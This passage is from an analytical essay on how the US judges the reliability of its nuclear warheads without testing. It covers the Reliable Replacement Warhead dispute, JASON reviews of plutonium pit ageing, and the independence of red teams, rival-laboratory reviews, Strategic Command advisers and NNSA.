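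Robert Civiak oversaw the Energy Department's weapons spending at the White House budget office from 1988 to 1999. In *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, a report for Tri-Valley CAREs, Civiak (2006) called the new warhead "merely the latest proposal" to preserve the laboratories' funding and jobs. He calculated that NNSA would spend one and a half times the Cold War annual average on weapons in 2006, after inflation, although it had fewer warheads and was developing fewer new ones. In his view, the laboratories had secured this spending by changing their argument over 20 years, from competition with the Soviet Union to the need for tests, then to stewardship, and finally to replacement.

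Congress had told the laboratories to stay within limits validated by past nuclear tests. Civiak also objected that, because those tests were secret and highly technical, the laboratories would have to interpret the limits themselves, as "the performers, the judge, and the jury". He preferred replacing worn parts with near-identical copies, as Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had proposed in 1978.

His history shows a motive, and he knew the budgets well. But rising costs do not show that the technical argument was false, since judging warheads may cost more without tests. The laboratories also had support from people with less to gain. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that refurbishment was "clearly not a sustainable approach". David Hobson, the Republican who sponsored the programme in the House, saw it as a way to shrink the weapons complex.

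The pit study weakened the case for replacing warheads just as NNSA was preparing to choose a design. Refurbished warheads could keep their old pits for decades, while the new warhead would have needed new ones. When NNSA announced the study, Brooks said that other factors determined how long a weapon lasts. The next day, the Nuclear Weapons Council declared the replacement warhead feasible.

Barry Hannah, who chaired the joint group that managed the replacement programme, told the Congressional Research Service that he was confident the refurbished W76 would last. He also said that the Navy had less need than other services for the new safety and security features.

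### JASON's doubts and Congress's refusal

JASON examined whether the laboratories could certify the new warhead without a test, at the request of House appropriators. It did not share the teams' confidence, and wrote in its August 2007 summary, "Certification is not yet assured" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Panel Questions Warhead Concept Plausibility*). JASON wrote that nobody could yet quantify how well computer models would predict the behaviour of a warhead that differed from a tested design. It wanted a larger role for peer review, more work on ways the warhead might fail, and a better understanding of its security mechanisms. It also advised carrying out more experiments than the certification plan included (quoted in Lewis (2007), *JASON Questions RRW*).

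NNSA announced this under the headline *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007). It said that its approach, "with additional technical, experimental and peer review enhancements", could show that the warhead was certifiable. Lewis replied that the Hindenburg would also have been fine with such enhancements. NNSA was franker with Congress. In a letter published in Lewis (2007), *NNSA Cover Letter to Congress*, its administrator listed and accepted JASON's recommendations, and noted that JASON had endorsed comparing margins with uncertainties.

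The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* concluded only that the warhead's design was not ready for engineering development, and acknowledged that JASON had not called the warhead unworkable. The federation also complained that the Energy Department always argued that it had to keep people working to preserve their skills.

Congress eliminated NNSA's $88.8 million request for 2008 and refused $10 million for 2009, and President Obama cancelled the programme in his 2010 budget. House appropriators had removed the money before JASON reported, and many members were worried about cost, nuclear strategy and the effect on other countries, so this was not a technical verdict. The laboratories never had to show that they could certify the design, and nobody knows whether they could have.

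### The 2009 study and the directors' objections

JASON's 2007 review did not address the main question of how replacing warheads compared with refurbishing them, because nobody had asked it to. In 2009 a House subcommittee requested a study that made this comparison. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) contradicted the argument that small changes were undermining the old warheads. It found "no evidence" that changes from ageing and refurbishment had increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads. It also said the country could extend their lives for decades, "with no anticipated loss in confidence", by methods like those already in use.

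The findings had exceptions. Missile warheads would need reused or replacement components if the government wanted new safety and security features inside the explosive package. JASON also warned that surveillance of the stockpile was becoming inadequate and that an unstable programme threatened expertise. The government had relaxed the military requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. JASON attributed this to better knowledge of how the warheads had always performed, not to decay, and thought refurbishment could restore all but one of the original major requirements.

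Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, disliked how people were interpreting the summary and asked the three laboratory directors for their views. They replied in January 2010. In *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*, Lugo quoted the letters from Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos and George Miller of Livermore, who in 1987 had written his laboratory's case for testing. Thomas Hunter of Sandia answered JASON point by point (Hunter 2010).

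| Subject | JASON | The directors |
|---|---|---|
| Changes so far | They had not increased the risk to certification | Hunter: they do reduce confidence in non-nuclear parts |
| The coming decades | Existing methods would be enough, with no expected loss of confidence | Miller: without the secret discussion, this understates the challenges and risks |
| Value of more research | Better understanding improves predictions and estimates of margins | Anastasio: nobody can know in advance that it will increase confidence |
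| Relaxed military requirements | They reflect better knowledge of the original warheads | Hunter: relaxing requirements is not sustainable |
| Surveillance and stability of the programme | Both are problems | All three agree |

Hunter had identified a real flaw in JASON's study, which concentrated on the explosive package even though its summary defined a warhead as the package together with its non-nuclear parts. Sandia's electronics become obsolete as well as old, and he did not believe the stockpile could last for decades without modern replacements. This advice would bring work to Sandia, but engineers can test such parts on a bench, so his claim was easier to check than a claim about the package. It was also compatible with refurbishment, which had always allowed new non-nuclear parts.

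Miller and Anastasio disagreed with JASON mainly about the future. In the passages Lugo quoted, they did not identify a warhead that was failing or a date when one would fail. Turner's press release quoted another warning from the letters, that the available remedies "are reaching their limits". This may have been true, but without the secret details outsiders can't tell which remedies the two men meant or how close the limits were.

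The Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010) accused the Los Alamos and Livermore directors of lobbying for money and of mixing technical observations with policy preferences. For example, Anastasio had presented safer explosives and built-in security features as part of sound stockpile management, although they had never been goals of stockpile management under him. This criticism is fair, because whether warheads need better security is partly a political question. However, the directors were answering a congressman and had not started the exchange.

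The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* gave a milder reading of the letters, arguing that none of the directors had contradicted JASON's central finding or called for new designs or nuclear tests to keep the warheads reliable. It still pointed to an "underlying institutional motivation" to gain resources.

The directors' later statements support the milder reading. The Obama administration requested $7 billion for the weapons programme for 2011, an increase of almost 10%, and promised another $5 billion over five years. Its nuclear policy of April 2010 also allowed the laboratories to consider refurbishment, reuse and replacement. The three directors said this gave them the flexibility to manage the stockpile "with an acceptable level of risk". In July they told senators they were comfortable with a policy of refurbishing and reusing parts wherever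 possible, although ten former directors were worried about it (Kramer, 2010, *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work*). The money may have won the directors over, or they may have wanted only to keep replacement available. The funding and the new policy came at the same time, so we can't tell from the public record which explanation is right.

### Who pays JASON?

NNSA pays for these reviews, even when Congress demands them. It contracts for JASON's work through the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit organisation that supports the group. JASON's customer therefore has an interest in its conclusions, although its members are mostly academics whose careers do not depend on the weapons budget.

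Critics have objected to this arrangement for decades. In *Stockpile Stewardship*, Mello (1995) argued that JASON was not independent because many members, including its chairman Sidney Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department. Drell later co-wrote the pit review with 12 others. In 2010, however, the Los Alamos Study Group, which Mello directs, cited JASON as an authority against the laboratories.

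In April 2019 the Defense Department ended the contract through which JASON worked. The Energy Department helped to restore it, according to Wikipedia's *JASON (advisory group)*. That November, JASON wrote its letter in favour of pit manufacturing. Nothing on the public record supports a suspicion that JASON wrote the letter out of gratitude, and its 2026 review was less helpful to its customer.

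JASON's record does not suggest that NNSA can buy the group's conclusions. JASON weakened the case for new pits in 2006, doubted the certification plan for the replacement warhead in 2007 and defended refurbishment in 2009. NNSA has more influence over the questions JASON answers and over what the public sees. In 2007 JASON did not consider the alternative to a new warhead, and in 2019 it answered a question that assumed a new factory. NNSA has also withheld the full 2026 report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) accused the agency of first trying to withhold even the unclassified summary.

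### Does ageing justify the new pits?

NNSA now plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Congress has required it to reach 80 a year. The agency's working estimate for the new plant is $25 billion, which it calls a "budgetary placeholder". It expects to finish construction between late 2031 and mid-2035. Liang (2026) reported these plans in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* and suggested that JASON's new findings might complicate the case for them. GAO had found in February that NNSA employees doubted the schedule.

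The Union of Concerned Scientists says that the new plutonium pits are for new warheads and that the ageing of existing pits is not yet a good reason to make more. The first claim fits the W87-1, because Livermore plans to make every part of it new. In 2020, however, NNSA said publicly that it planned to reuse some old pits and replace others, and it described production as one way to reduce the risk from ageing.

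That argument does not disappear if pits last a century. Suppose that the country wants to keep 4,000 warheads with pits made between 1979 and 1989, and that its factories can make 80 new pits a year. Replacing them all would take 50 years:

| If pits last | The newest old pits reach their limit in | Full production must begin by |
|---|---|---|
| 85 years | 2074 | 2024 |
| 100 years | 2089 | 2039 |
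| 150 years | 2139 | 2089 |

The country is already late in starting to produce new pits if the laboratories' 2006 estimate is right, but it has some time if JASON's is. Both estimates are minimums, so the pits may last much longer. Keeping 2,000 warheads instead of 4,000 would also postpone the starting date under either estimate by 25 years. How soon the country needs the factories therefore depends on how many warheads it wants as well as how fast plutonium ages.

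The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists proposed putting Savannah River on hold until Los Alamos showed that it could reliably make 10 to 20 pits a year. The country would then have a working production line to copy if pits aged faster than expected. Defenders of the larger plan can reply that factories have repeatedly taken longer to build than NNSA promised, and that copying a line would take years too. Even the Los Alamos Study Group (2023), which opposes the factories and argued that ageing was not the main reason for making pits, said that nobody could claim to know pits would last 100 years or more.

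The W87-1 revives the other argument over the replacement warhead, about whether a laboratory can certify a newly made design without a nuclear test. JASON concluded in 2009 that the difficulty of certification depends on the details of each design and its margins, regardless of whether the laboratory calls the work refurbishment, reuse or replacement. JASON's 2007 doubts about the replacement warhead therefore do not settle whether the W87-1 can be certified without a test.

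The verdicts below apply to individual claims. NNSA often made the public case for new work, so an exaggeration by the agency does not prove that laboratory scientists agreed with it.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pits might last only 45 to 60 years | Honest uncertainty | The figure was a minimum, and the laboratories' own research raised it |
| Accumulated changes were making the old warheads harder to certify | Exaggeration | JASON examined the deployed warheads in 2009 and found no evidence of added risk |
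| The laboratories could certify the replacement warhead without a test | Undecided | The teams were confident too early, but Congress ended the programme before they could prove it |
| JASON's 2009 summary understated future risks | Honest uncertainty at Sandia, undecided for the other two | Hunter showed that the summary claimed too much about non-nuclear parts, but the evidence on explosive packages is secret |
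| Ageing makes new pits necessary | Exaggeration if it means now, honest uncertainty about later decades | JASON found slow ageing and no present loss of performance, but new lifetime assessments are not due until 2030 |
| Livermore can certify the W87-1 without a test | Undecided | The laboratory has not yet certified it |

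## How independent are the existing checks on the laboratories?

JASON examines a warhead question only when Congress or the government asks it to. In an ordinary year, the people who check a laboratory director's judgement work in the weapons programme or have retired from it.

| Check | Who provides the reviewers | Who pays | What they can use | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
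| Red team | The director of the laboratory under review, from all three laboratories | The laboratories, since the team has no budget of its own | Documents and interviews | That director |
| Rival laboratory's team | The other design laboratory | NNSA, with money from Congress | Test records and its own computer models | The director of the laboratory under review |
| Strategic Command's advisers | The Defense Department | The Defense Department | Briefings, mostly from the people who do the work | The Commander, then both departments |
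| NNSA | Its own officials | Congress | Drafts of the technical reports | The laboratories |

### Red teams

Congress made red teams compulsory in the defence act for fiscal year 2003, soon after the Foster panel recommended them in *Expectations for the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship Program* (2002). The panel, chaired by the former Livermore director John Foster, had also called the W76 review too slow. It complained that the programme had become complacent, and that when somebody raised a possible way for a warhead to fail, staff too often found reasons why they should not or could not investigate. The panel wanted a red team in each laboratory to ask "what might fail in the stockpile?" and to offer the director alternatives.

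By law, each laboratory head now sets up a red team that includes experts from both other laboratories. At Los Alamos, the director charters the team every February. According to Shalles, members read drafts of the annual assessment reports, interview managers and staff, attend the director's briefings and deliver a written report in August, before the director signs the letter.

Red teams have considerable freedom to ask questions. Laboratory officials told GAO in 2006 that members could interview employees without warning management. Some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. Retired designers no longer need promotions, but they may still be judging warheads they helped to design.

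The red teams had no separate budgets and could not run experiments or collect data. If a member suspected that a computer model overstated the margin of an ageing primary, the member could ask to see the calculation, point out a doubtful assumption and recommend an experiment. If the director declined to pay for the experiment, the team had an objection but no estimate of its own to compare with the laboratory's. The teams were therefore better at exposing weak arguments than at showing that a strong-looking argument was wrong.

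The red team's objections also reach the government through the laboratory director, whom they may embarrass. The law requires the director's letter to summarise and discuss the team's findings and recommendations, but the director writes the summary, and the law does not require the team's own report to go with it. Wallace, writing as director of Los Alamos in 2018, referred to "my independent Red Team", which is accurate in that the team is free to criticise but reports only to the director.

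How widely a laboratory shares the findings internally also matters. In 2006 the Los Alamos team's findings went to the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely with staff. If many colleagues have read an objection, somebody is more likely to notice and complain when the director plays it down in the letter.

### A second set of calculations

Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other more deeply because each has its own designers and computer models. They do this through the Independent Nuclear Weapon Assessment Process, or INWAP, which their directors and NNSA began in 2008. A team from one laboratory models the other's warhead and simulates its performance against the military requirements. Livermore has four teams for the Los Alamos warheads, one each for the B61, W76, W78 and W88.

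Congress authorised the arrangement in the defence act for fiscal year 2010, which calls the reviewers "dual validation teams". The laboratories use a different name for them. The teams must come from the laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead, have access to surveillance and nuclear test data for every warhead in the stockpile, and carry out independent calculations and experiments. However, the law only permits NNSA's administrator to establish these teams, whereas it requires the laboratory heads to use red teams.

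The director of the laboratory under review has more control than the law suggests. The director chooses the issues, as the National Academies noted in 2015, and receives the rival team's report. The director then considers that report alongside a response from the warhead's own design team and summarises the results in the annual letter.

A director's choice of questions need not reflect bad intent. The director has to sign a personal judgement about warheads that may outlast several careers, and has good reason to want to hear bad news early. But a director who would rather not hear about a particular weakness can leave it off the list of questions. Congress could not easily spot the omission, because it would see only a summary of the questions the director did ask.

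The timetable creates a smaller weakness. According to Shalles, the Livermore teams gave preliminary reports to Los Alamos technical staff in April and to a deputy director in July. They briefed the director in August but did not deliver their written reports until December, at least two months after he had signed the letter. The early exchanges let Los Alamos correct misunderstandings about its warheads, but they also gave the designers four months to try to talk the reviewers out of an awkward finding before the director heard it. The letter also relied on a briefing that readers could not yet compare with a finished report.

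In 2002, the Foster panel proposed that the directors of both Los Alamos and Livermore receive the rival laboratory's review and the design team's answers. A year earlier, Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2001), in *FY 2000 Report to Congress*, had also asked for written reviews to go to the Nuclear Weapons Council. Either rule would make an objection harder to hide, because somebody outside the laboratory would have a copy. The laboratories moved some way towards this in 2006, when they first brought the two directors together to hear technical briefings from both staffs.

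The government can also separate the judge from the designer more drastically, by transferring responsibility for a warhead to another laboratory. In 2001 it gave Livermore the job of refurbishing the W80, a Los Alamos design. This was the first time a laboratory had taken over the continuing evaluation of a warhead it had not designed. Livermore had to study the design thoroughly before changing anything, and Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times. Also in 2001, Agnew and colleagues described the idea that each laboratory owned its designs as an "obsolescent belief". They wanted both laboratories to be responsible for the whole stockpile. Most warheads nevertheless stayed with their original laboratories.

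### Should reviewers be opponents?

Agnew and colleagues thought that review between laboratories should be "inherently adversarial", so they rejected an Energy Department proposal to replace dual revalidation, the slow double review of the W76, with studies in which one laboratory re-examined its own data and codes. The National Academies, by contrast, praised INWAP for letting scientists be frank with each other, since its results were only for the director's use and decided nobody's funding. Current and former directors said the process worked because it had no winner or loser.

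The contest over the Reliable Replacement Warhead gives some evidence for each opinion. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by the designers, their managers and officials from NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism substantially improved both designs, but it also caused "deep-seated negative feelings" at Los Alamos and Livermore, and a mistrust of NNSA that the National Academies still found in 2015. Congress made the resentment worse by cancelling the programme before either team could build a prototype to show that its design was practical.

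The rivals at that meeting were competing to design the country's next warhead, and the audience included the people who would choose the winner. An ordinary review of an old warhead involves no such competition. The episode therefore shows the danger of combining a review with a competition, but it is weaker evidence that firm criticism between laboratories must cause lasting damage. It also doesn't show that a review has to stay with one director for reviewers to be frank.

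### Eight hundred reviews a year

Each of the three laboratories told the National Academies committee that it took part in about 800 reviews a year, covering weapon systems and the science behind them. About 400 of these involved only the laboratory's own staff. At Los Alamos and Livermore, about 200 of the others included people from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and about 200 included at least one person from outside it, such as an academic, a military customer or a British weapons scientist.

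These figures are rough because only two of the three laboratories counted reviews of work on foreign weapons and nuclear forensics. They are also a poor guide to how thorough the reviews were, because the total includes casual consultations between colleagues as well as formal inquiries. The committee heard of no written procedures for reviews at Los Alamos or Livermore, except for a few kinds of formal review, including INWAP and the red teams.

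Sandia had stricter written procedures. Its guidance, adopted in September 2014, called for broad participation by outside experts. But the committee learned from Sandia's staff that same month that component reviews only occasionally included any, perhaps because Sandia has no American counterpart with the same range of expertise in non-nuclear parts. Sandia also has an internal team that assesses the safety, security and reliability of its systems and reports to the laboratory's director. The team's members all come from Sandia and serve for up to three years, so they presumably expect to return to departments whose work they have judged.

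An outside reviewer can catch mistakes that a laboratory's own reviewers miss. Sandia made an error in the mathematics behind a signal in a warhead's arming, fuzing and firing system, which was part of the warhead's safety design, and its reviewers missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapon systems found the error, and the US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

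Something similar happened in the research on plutonium. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much ageing mattered, and both were designing experiments to find out. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested an approach that both laboratories adopted, and it improved their understanding.

These cases weaken the argument that only a warhead designer can usefully check a warhead. Some errors are in mathematics or materials science, where a competent outsider may be more likely to notice them than a colleague who has accepted the same assumption for years. But the laboratories chose these examples to show the value of review, so they can't be used to estimate how many errors outsiders would find if they looked more often, or how many the laboratories' own staff catch first. The laboratories also described significant design and production problems that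 internal reviewers had found.

The reviewers had no power to make anyone fix the problems they found. In one case, a production team did not fully address a concern because the reviewers' results were not solid enough to persuade it to spend the money. In others, the Air Force or Navy did not adopt the recommended changes, perhaps because of the cost or the effect on other military systems.

### Why shared methods weaken a second opinion

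In 2015 Los Alamos and Livermore used different computer codes and physics models. They had even taken different approaches to plutonium's equation of state, which describes how the metal's pressure, density and temperature are related. If their models predict the same yield, both laboratories have more reason to trust the result. If the predictions differ, at least one model is wrong, and the laboratories try to find out why.

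Some observers told the National Academies that the two laboratories' independence from each other was at risk. Staff and managers were moving between them, and the Energy Department and others were encouraging them to share codes and methods of analysis. The Academies' committee advised the laboratory directors to watch who served on review panels.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the concern is serious. Suppose that each laboratory, working alone, would miss 20% of the serious flaws in a warhead. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a flaw in only 20% of 20% of cases, or 4%. Now let c be the share of flaws that both miss for a common reason, such as an error in a code they share. Each laboratory still misses 20% overall, and the rest of their mistakes are unrelated. The share of flaws that escape both is then:

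both miss = c + (0.2 − c)² / (1 − c)

| Flaws missed for a common reason | Missed by each laboratory | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

The second opinion gradually loses its value down the table, even though neither laboratory becomes less competent. In the last row, Livermore reviews a Los Alamos warhead and finds nothing that Los Alamos would have missed on its own.

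The example leaves out the benefits of sharing. If one laboratory has a better model of plutonium, its rival's designers will make fewer mistakes by borrowing it, and the 20% figure will fall. Los Alamos and Livermore settled some long-standing differences over the equation of state by comparing how well each approach fitted the data, which reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. The danger is greater when the laboratories adopt a common method to save money or avoid an argument, before they know which method is right.

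Using different codes can't remove every source of error the laboratories share. Both check their simulations against the limited records of old nuclear tests. If those tests didn't capture some effect of aging, two teams may agree because they have made the same error.

### The second laboratory

The rival laboratory is the main remedy for the conflict of interest. But the government kept it in the weapons business partly for that purpose, so the argument for it is somewhat circular.

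After the Cold War, it was unclear whether the United States needed two laboratories to design explosive packages. In July 1994 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, included a single design laboratory among its options for cutting costs, and suggested Los Alamos. Livermore would still have helped look after the stockpile. The office estimated that this option would save $365 million a year from 1999, according to the American Institute of Physics's *CBO Paper Looks at DOE’s Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1994). But most of the option's other elements were unrelated to merging design work. It would also have ended activity at the Nevada test site, cancelled the National Ignition Facility and cut joint research with industry.

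A more direct threat to Livermore came in February 1995 from a task force chosen by the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola. The Galvin report found that Livermore duplicated other laboratories' work more than any other Energy Department laboratory did. It recommended moving nuclear weapons design and development to Los Alamos and having Livermore concentrate on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. O'Leary at first said she was "favorably disposed" to phasing out Livermore's weapons work over five years.

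By September O'Leary had changed her mind. She said that the move would save just under $50 million a year, which was not worth the risk to the stockpile, according to AIP's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*. The planned ban on testing had strengthened the case for a second opinion. AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995) reported her explanation that the Defense Department "was not comfortable" without a review function independent of Los Alamos, and that Livermore would provide it. It also described an interagency study that cited a University of California panel's advice to keep all three laboratories for about ten years, because nobody had yet developed the science of judging warheads without tests. The university still ran Los Alamos and Livermore, so it had a stake in the panel's advice.

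Representative Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican who wanted an independent commission to restructure the laboratories, complained that O'Leary had asked her department to evaluate its own programmes. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, thought the decision was based more on politics than on science or defence. Galvin was calmer and called the decision "a judgment call".

In 2002 the Foster panel wrote that the competition of ideas was the reason for having two nuclear design laboratories, and that the main purpose of keeping both was now to search more rigorously for the best ways to maintain confidence in the stockpile. Livermore and Los Alamos therefore each benefit from the belief that the other's warheads need an expert second opinion.

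This interest does not make a particular review unreliable. It may even make the reviewers more thorough, because a laboratory shows why the country needs it when it finds a fault in its rival's warhead. The circularity matters more in deciding whether the reviews justify the cost of a second laboratory, or whether warheads have become easy enough to judge that one laboratory would be enough, because the people with the best technical knowledge have a stake in the answer. An outsider could count the serious faults that rival teams had found and the responsible laboratory had missed. A high count would justify the second laboratory, but a low count could mean either that the warheads were sound or that both laboratories had missed the same faults.

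### Strategic Command's advisers

The advisers to Strategic Command have a more independent reporting line than a red team or a rival laboratory, because they answer to the Commander, who has to rely on the warheads but does not design or build them. However, most of the advisers are veterans of the laboratories, the armed services or defence contractors, which limits their independence in other respects.

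The advisers set part of the agenda for their week-long meeting each June. Before the 2006 meeting, they asked Los Alamos and Livermore to report on the method of comparing margins with uncertainties and on the nearly finished study of plutonium lifetimes. They also asked NNSA how it would deal with shortfalls in surveillance. Their objections can reach more people than a red team's, because their report goes to the Defense and Energy Departments as well as the Commander, and members brief a committee of the Nuclear Weapons Council.

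The reviewers cannot go very deep in a week of briefings. A National Academies committee understood this to be the only standing technical review of whole weapons, and said it had led the laboratories to do more research or closer surveillance on some subjects. But the committee did not consider the review detailed enough to count as a true peer review. Committee members who had been associated with the process thought it very valuable, though they were partly judging their own work.

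Money also limits what the advisers can do. They belong to Strategic Command's Strategic Advisory Group, which has an estimated budget of $400,000 a year for meetings and travel, according to PRIA's *Department of War Lives On?* (2026). That is enough to bring experts together, but not to repeat a laboratory's simulations. The public can't observe their work either. Inside Defense reported a notice of a two-day closed meeting of the group to assess the stockpile and discuss other matters.

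The defense secretary can also dismiss such advisers. On 23 April 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the dismissal of all members of the committees covered by a recent review, saying that the department needed "fresh thinking" (Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025)). According to Maher's *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (2025), the order applied to panels whose members are not appointed by the President or Congress, so it probably covered the Strategic Advisory Group. The order came about six weeks before the usual date of the stockpile meeting. It is unclear who advised the Commander that June or how many former members returned.

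The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, renewed the group in May 2026 as a discretionary committee, meaning that no law requires it (Department of War, 2026). The Commander must send the President an assessment every year, but could lawfully write it without these advisers.

New members could be an improvement. Agnew and colleagues urged the team in 2001 to renew itself by bringing in more people, and a group of retired experts can easily become a circle of old colleagues. But replacing everyone at once would lose experience. A reviewer who has heard briefings on the same warhead for ten years may notice when an old concern is dropped from the slides without comment. Mass dismissal could also make the next members reluctant to offend the department. There is no evidence that Hegseth's order was related to advice about warheads.

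### NNSA as a check

NNSA has more power over the laboratories than any of these reviewers does. It sets the minimum contents of the annual assessment reports, and its officials comment on the accuracy of the drafts. It also briefs Strategic Command's advisers and helps prepare the two Secretaries' report to the President. A laboratory has to take NNSA's objections to a draft seriously, because NNSA controls the laboratory's budget and its contractor's fee.

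NNSA is the least independent of the checks because it promotes the warhead programmes in Congress, takes the blame for delays and depends on the laboratories for most of its technical knowledge. It may also press the laboratories to gather less evidence, as when it worried about the cost of Livermore's cautious testing of the W87-1. The law gives the laboratory directors some protection from the agency by requiring that their letters reach the President unchanged.

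NNSA does not always get an outside opinion when it could. In 2023, The Cipher Brief's *What's Impacting Assurance in the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile?* quoted a GAO report on Zeus, an instrument for measuring nuclear chain reactions in plutonium during experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. NNSA planned to use the results to study the effects of ageing and support new warhead designs. But as of May that year, NNSA had no plan for independent assessments of whether the technology was ready. Staff at Los Alamos and the Nevada site said they would rely on their own assessment processes.

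Design changes had already delayed the project by about two years, because the instrument no longer fitted the tunnel that NNSA had intended for it. This was a failure of project management rather than a mistaken judgement about a warhead, but it matters for the annual assessment because experiments like these are the laboratories' best source of new evidence on how plutonium behaves late in an implosion.

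GAO is more independent than the agency it audits, since it works for Congress and has no warheads to promote. But its auditors examined management, schedules and procedures, and did not recalculate how a primary would perform.

### Do the checks address the right question?

Even an independent reviewer can miss problems if the question is too easy. The Foster panel complained in 2002 that the President's guidance asked the laboratories "a very narrow question", which was whether any technical problem required an immediate return to nuclear testing. A director could truthfully answer no every year while margins shrank, replacement parts ran out or experienced designers retired.

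The panel wanted the directors to report on the wider condition of the stockpile and to compare ways of dealing with each problem. A laboratory might change how the military maintained a warhead, refurbish it, or suggest a different one that had already passed its nuclear tests. The military might also use the weapon differently. The panel also asked for reports on the laboratories' scientific tools, the production plants and the country's readiness to test.

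Congress adopted much of this in the act that created the red teams, including the statements on tools, factories and readiness to test. But the law gives the comparison with other warheads to the Commander of Strategic Command. A laboratory director does not have to say whether a rival laboratory's warhead could do the same job better, even though the director may be best able to judge. This avoids yearly quarrels between Los Alamos and Livermore, but it lets the directors omit the comparison that a warhead's designers would find least comfortable.

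The panel had its own ties to the laboratories. Foster and Agnew had both directed weapons laboratories, and the senior advisers to its 2001 report included Thomas Hunter and Michael Anastasio, who later led Sandia and Los Alamos. The panel also recommended work on advanced weapon concepts at all three laboratories. A wider question helps an honest director warn the President about trouble ahead, but it also gives a director more opportunities to ask for money. A director could not easily use the narrow question to justify a budget request unless the answer was yes.

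Agnew and colleagues drew attention to another gap in their 2001 report, this time in the reliability figures used by military planners. Official reports had always treated the nuclear explosive package as 100% reliable, because there were too few nuclear tests to support a statistical estimate. The reliability given for a warhead was therefore only the reliability of its other parts. If those parts would work 95% of the time, planners saw a figure of 95%. If the package would really work 90% of the time, the correct figure was:

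0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%

The report warned that readers who did not understand this could have "misplaced confidence" in the warheads. At the time, Los Alamos and Livermore were starting to develop their comparison of margins with uncertainties, which GAO later found they used to support their reliability estimates, so the classified figures may look different today. But even if reviewers had checked every non-nuclear part correctly in 2001, they would not have reduced this error, because it came from the rule for reporting the result.

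Agnew and colleagues also worried that parts of the process might discourage people from reporting problems. If the government usually published a reassuring memorandum, its absence one year would reveal that something was wrong, and officials would be under pressure to avoid that. Agnew and colleagues therefore welcomed the secrecy when Congress had just required the memorandum to be classified every year. A director can now report a fault without causing public alarm, but outsiders can't find out how often directors have done so, or whether a red team, a rival laboratory or the warhead's own designers first found the fault.

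## Could anyone else judge the warheads better?

Someone more independent than the weapons laboratories could still be worse at judging warheads. Defenders of the present system can argue that almost nobody else has the knowledge, that the laboratory directors are accountable for their judgements because they sign them, that the law protects the directors when they report bad news, and that the weapons establishment has reported expensive faults in its own products. Each argument has some force, but none applies to every part of a warhead or to everyone who works on it.

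### Who else knows enough?

Jill Hruby, who directed Sandia and later ran NNSA, received about 100 hours of briefings for each annual assessment and then could need four to six weeks to write her letter, according to a summary of her talk in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*. A panel that met for a few days could not learn as much. Few people outside Los Alamos and Livermore could even repeat a simulation of an American primary, let alone judge whether the result was plausible.

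The argument is much weaker for the parts that engineers can test. Each year Sandia takes about 13 weapons of each type, removes the explosive package, and drops, burns, spins or electrifies the rest. It follows a "90-10-2" rule, under which the sample should give a 90% chance of finding, within two years, any defect that affects 10% of the weapons. If f is the share of weapons with a defect, and the tests always expose it, the chance that a two-year sample of 26 includes at least one defective weapon is:

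chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)²⁶

| Share of weapons with the defect | Chance of finding it within two years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 2% | 41% |

Sandia samples slightly more weapons than the rule requires. In 2006 Civiak gave the annual number as 11, which would just meet the rule. But Sandia would probably miss a defect that affects one weapon in 50 over the same period. A statistician who knew nothing about warhead design could check these figures, and officials could then decide whether to use up more weapons for a better chance of finding such a defect.

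Even for the explosive package, the insiders' advantage has changed. A physicist who was 25 at the last American nuclear test in 1992 is now about 59, so most people who assess warheads today must have learned from records, experiments and simulations. An outsider with a security clearance could study the same material, but it would take years, and the laboratories would still have the staff who work with it every day.

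### What do the signature and the unaltered letter guarantee?

A director who signs a letter can't later blame a committee for it, and the Secretaries can't alter the letter. Hruby also saw the letter as a chance to raise worrying trends in the data or the laboratory's culture.

A separate rule covers urgent faults. Under the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, a laboratory head who discovers a problem with a "significant bearing" on confidence in a weapon must report it to NNSA as soon as practicable. NNSA must then send the report, with its own comments, to the defence committees of Congress, the two Secretaries and the President within ten days.

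These rules stop a director's superiors from softening bad news, but they don't correct for a director who is too confident or whose staff have already softened it. The director also decides whether a difficulty is significant enough to report. Having to sign does little to make a director careful when a mistake about an explosive package can stay hidden for decades.

### Whom does the law protect?

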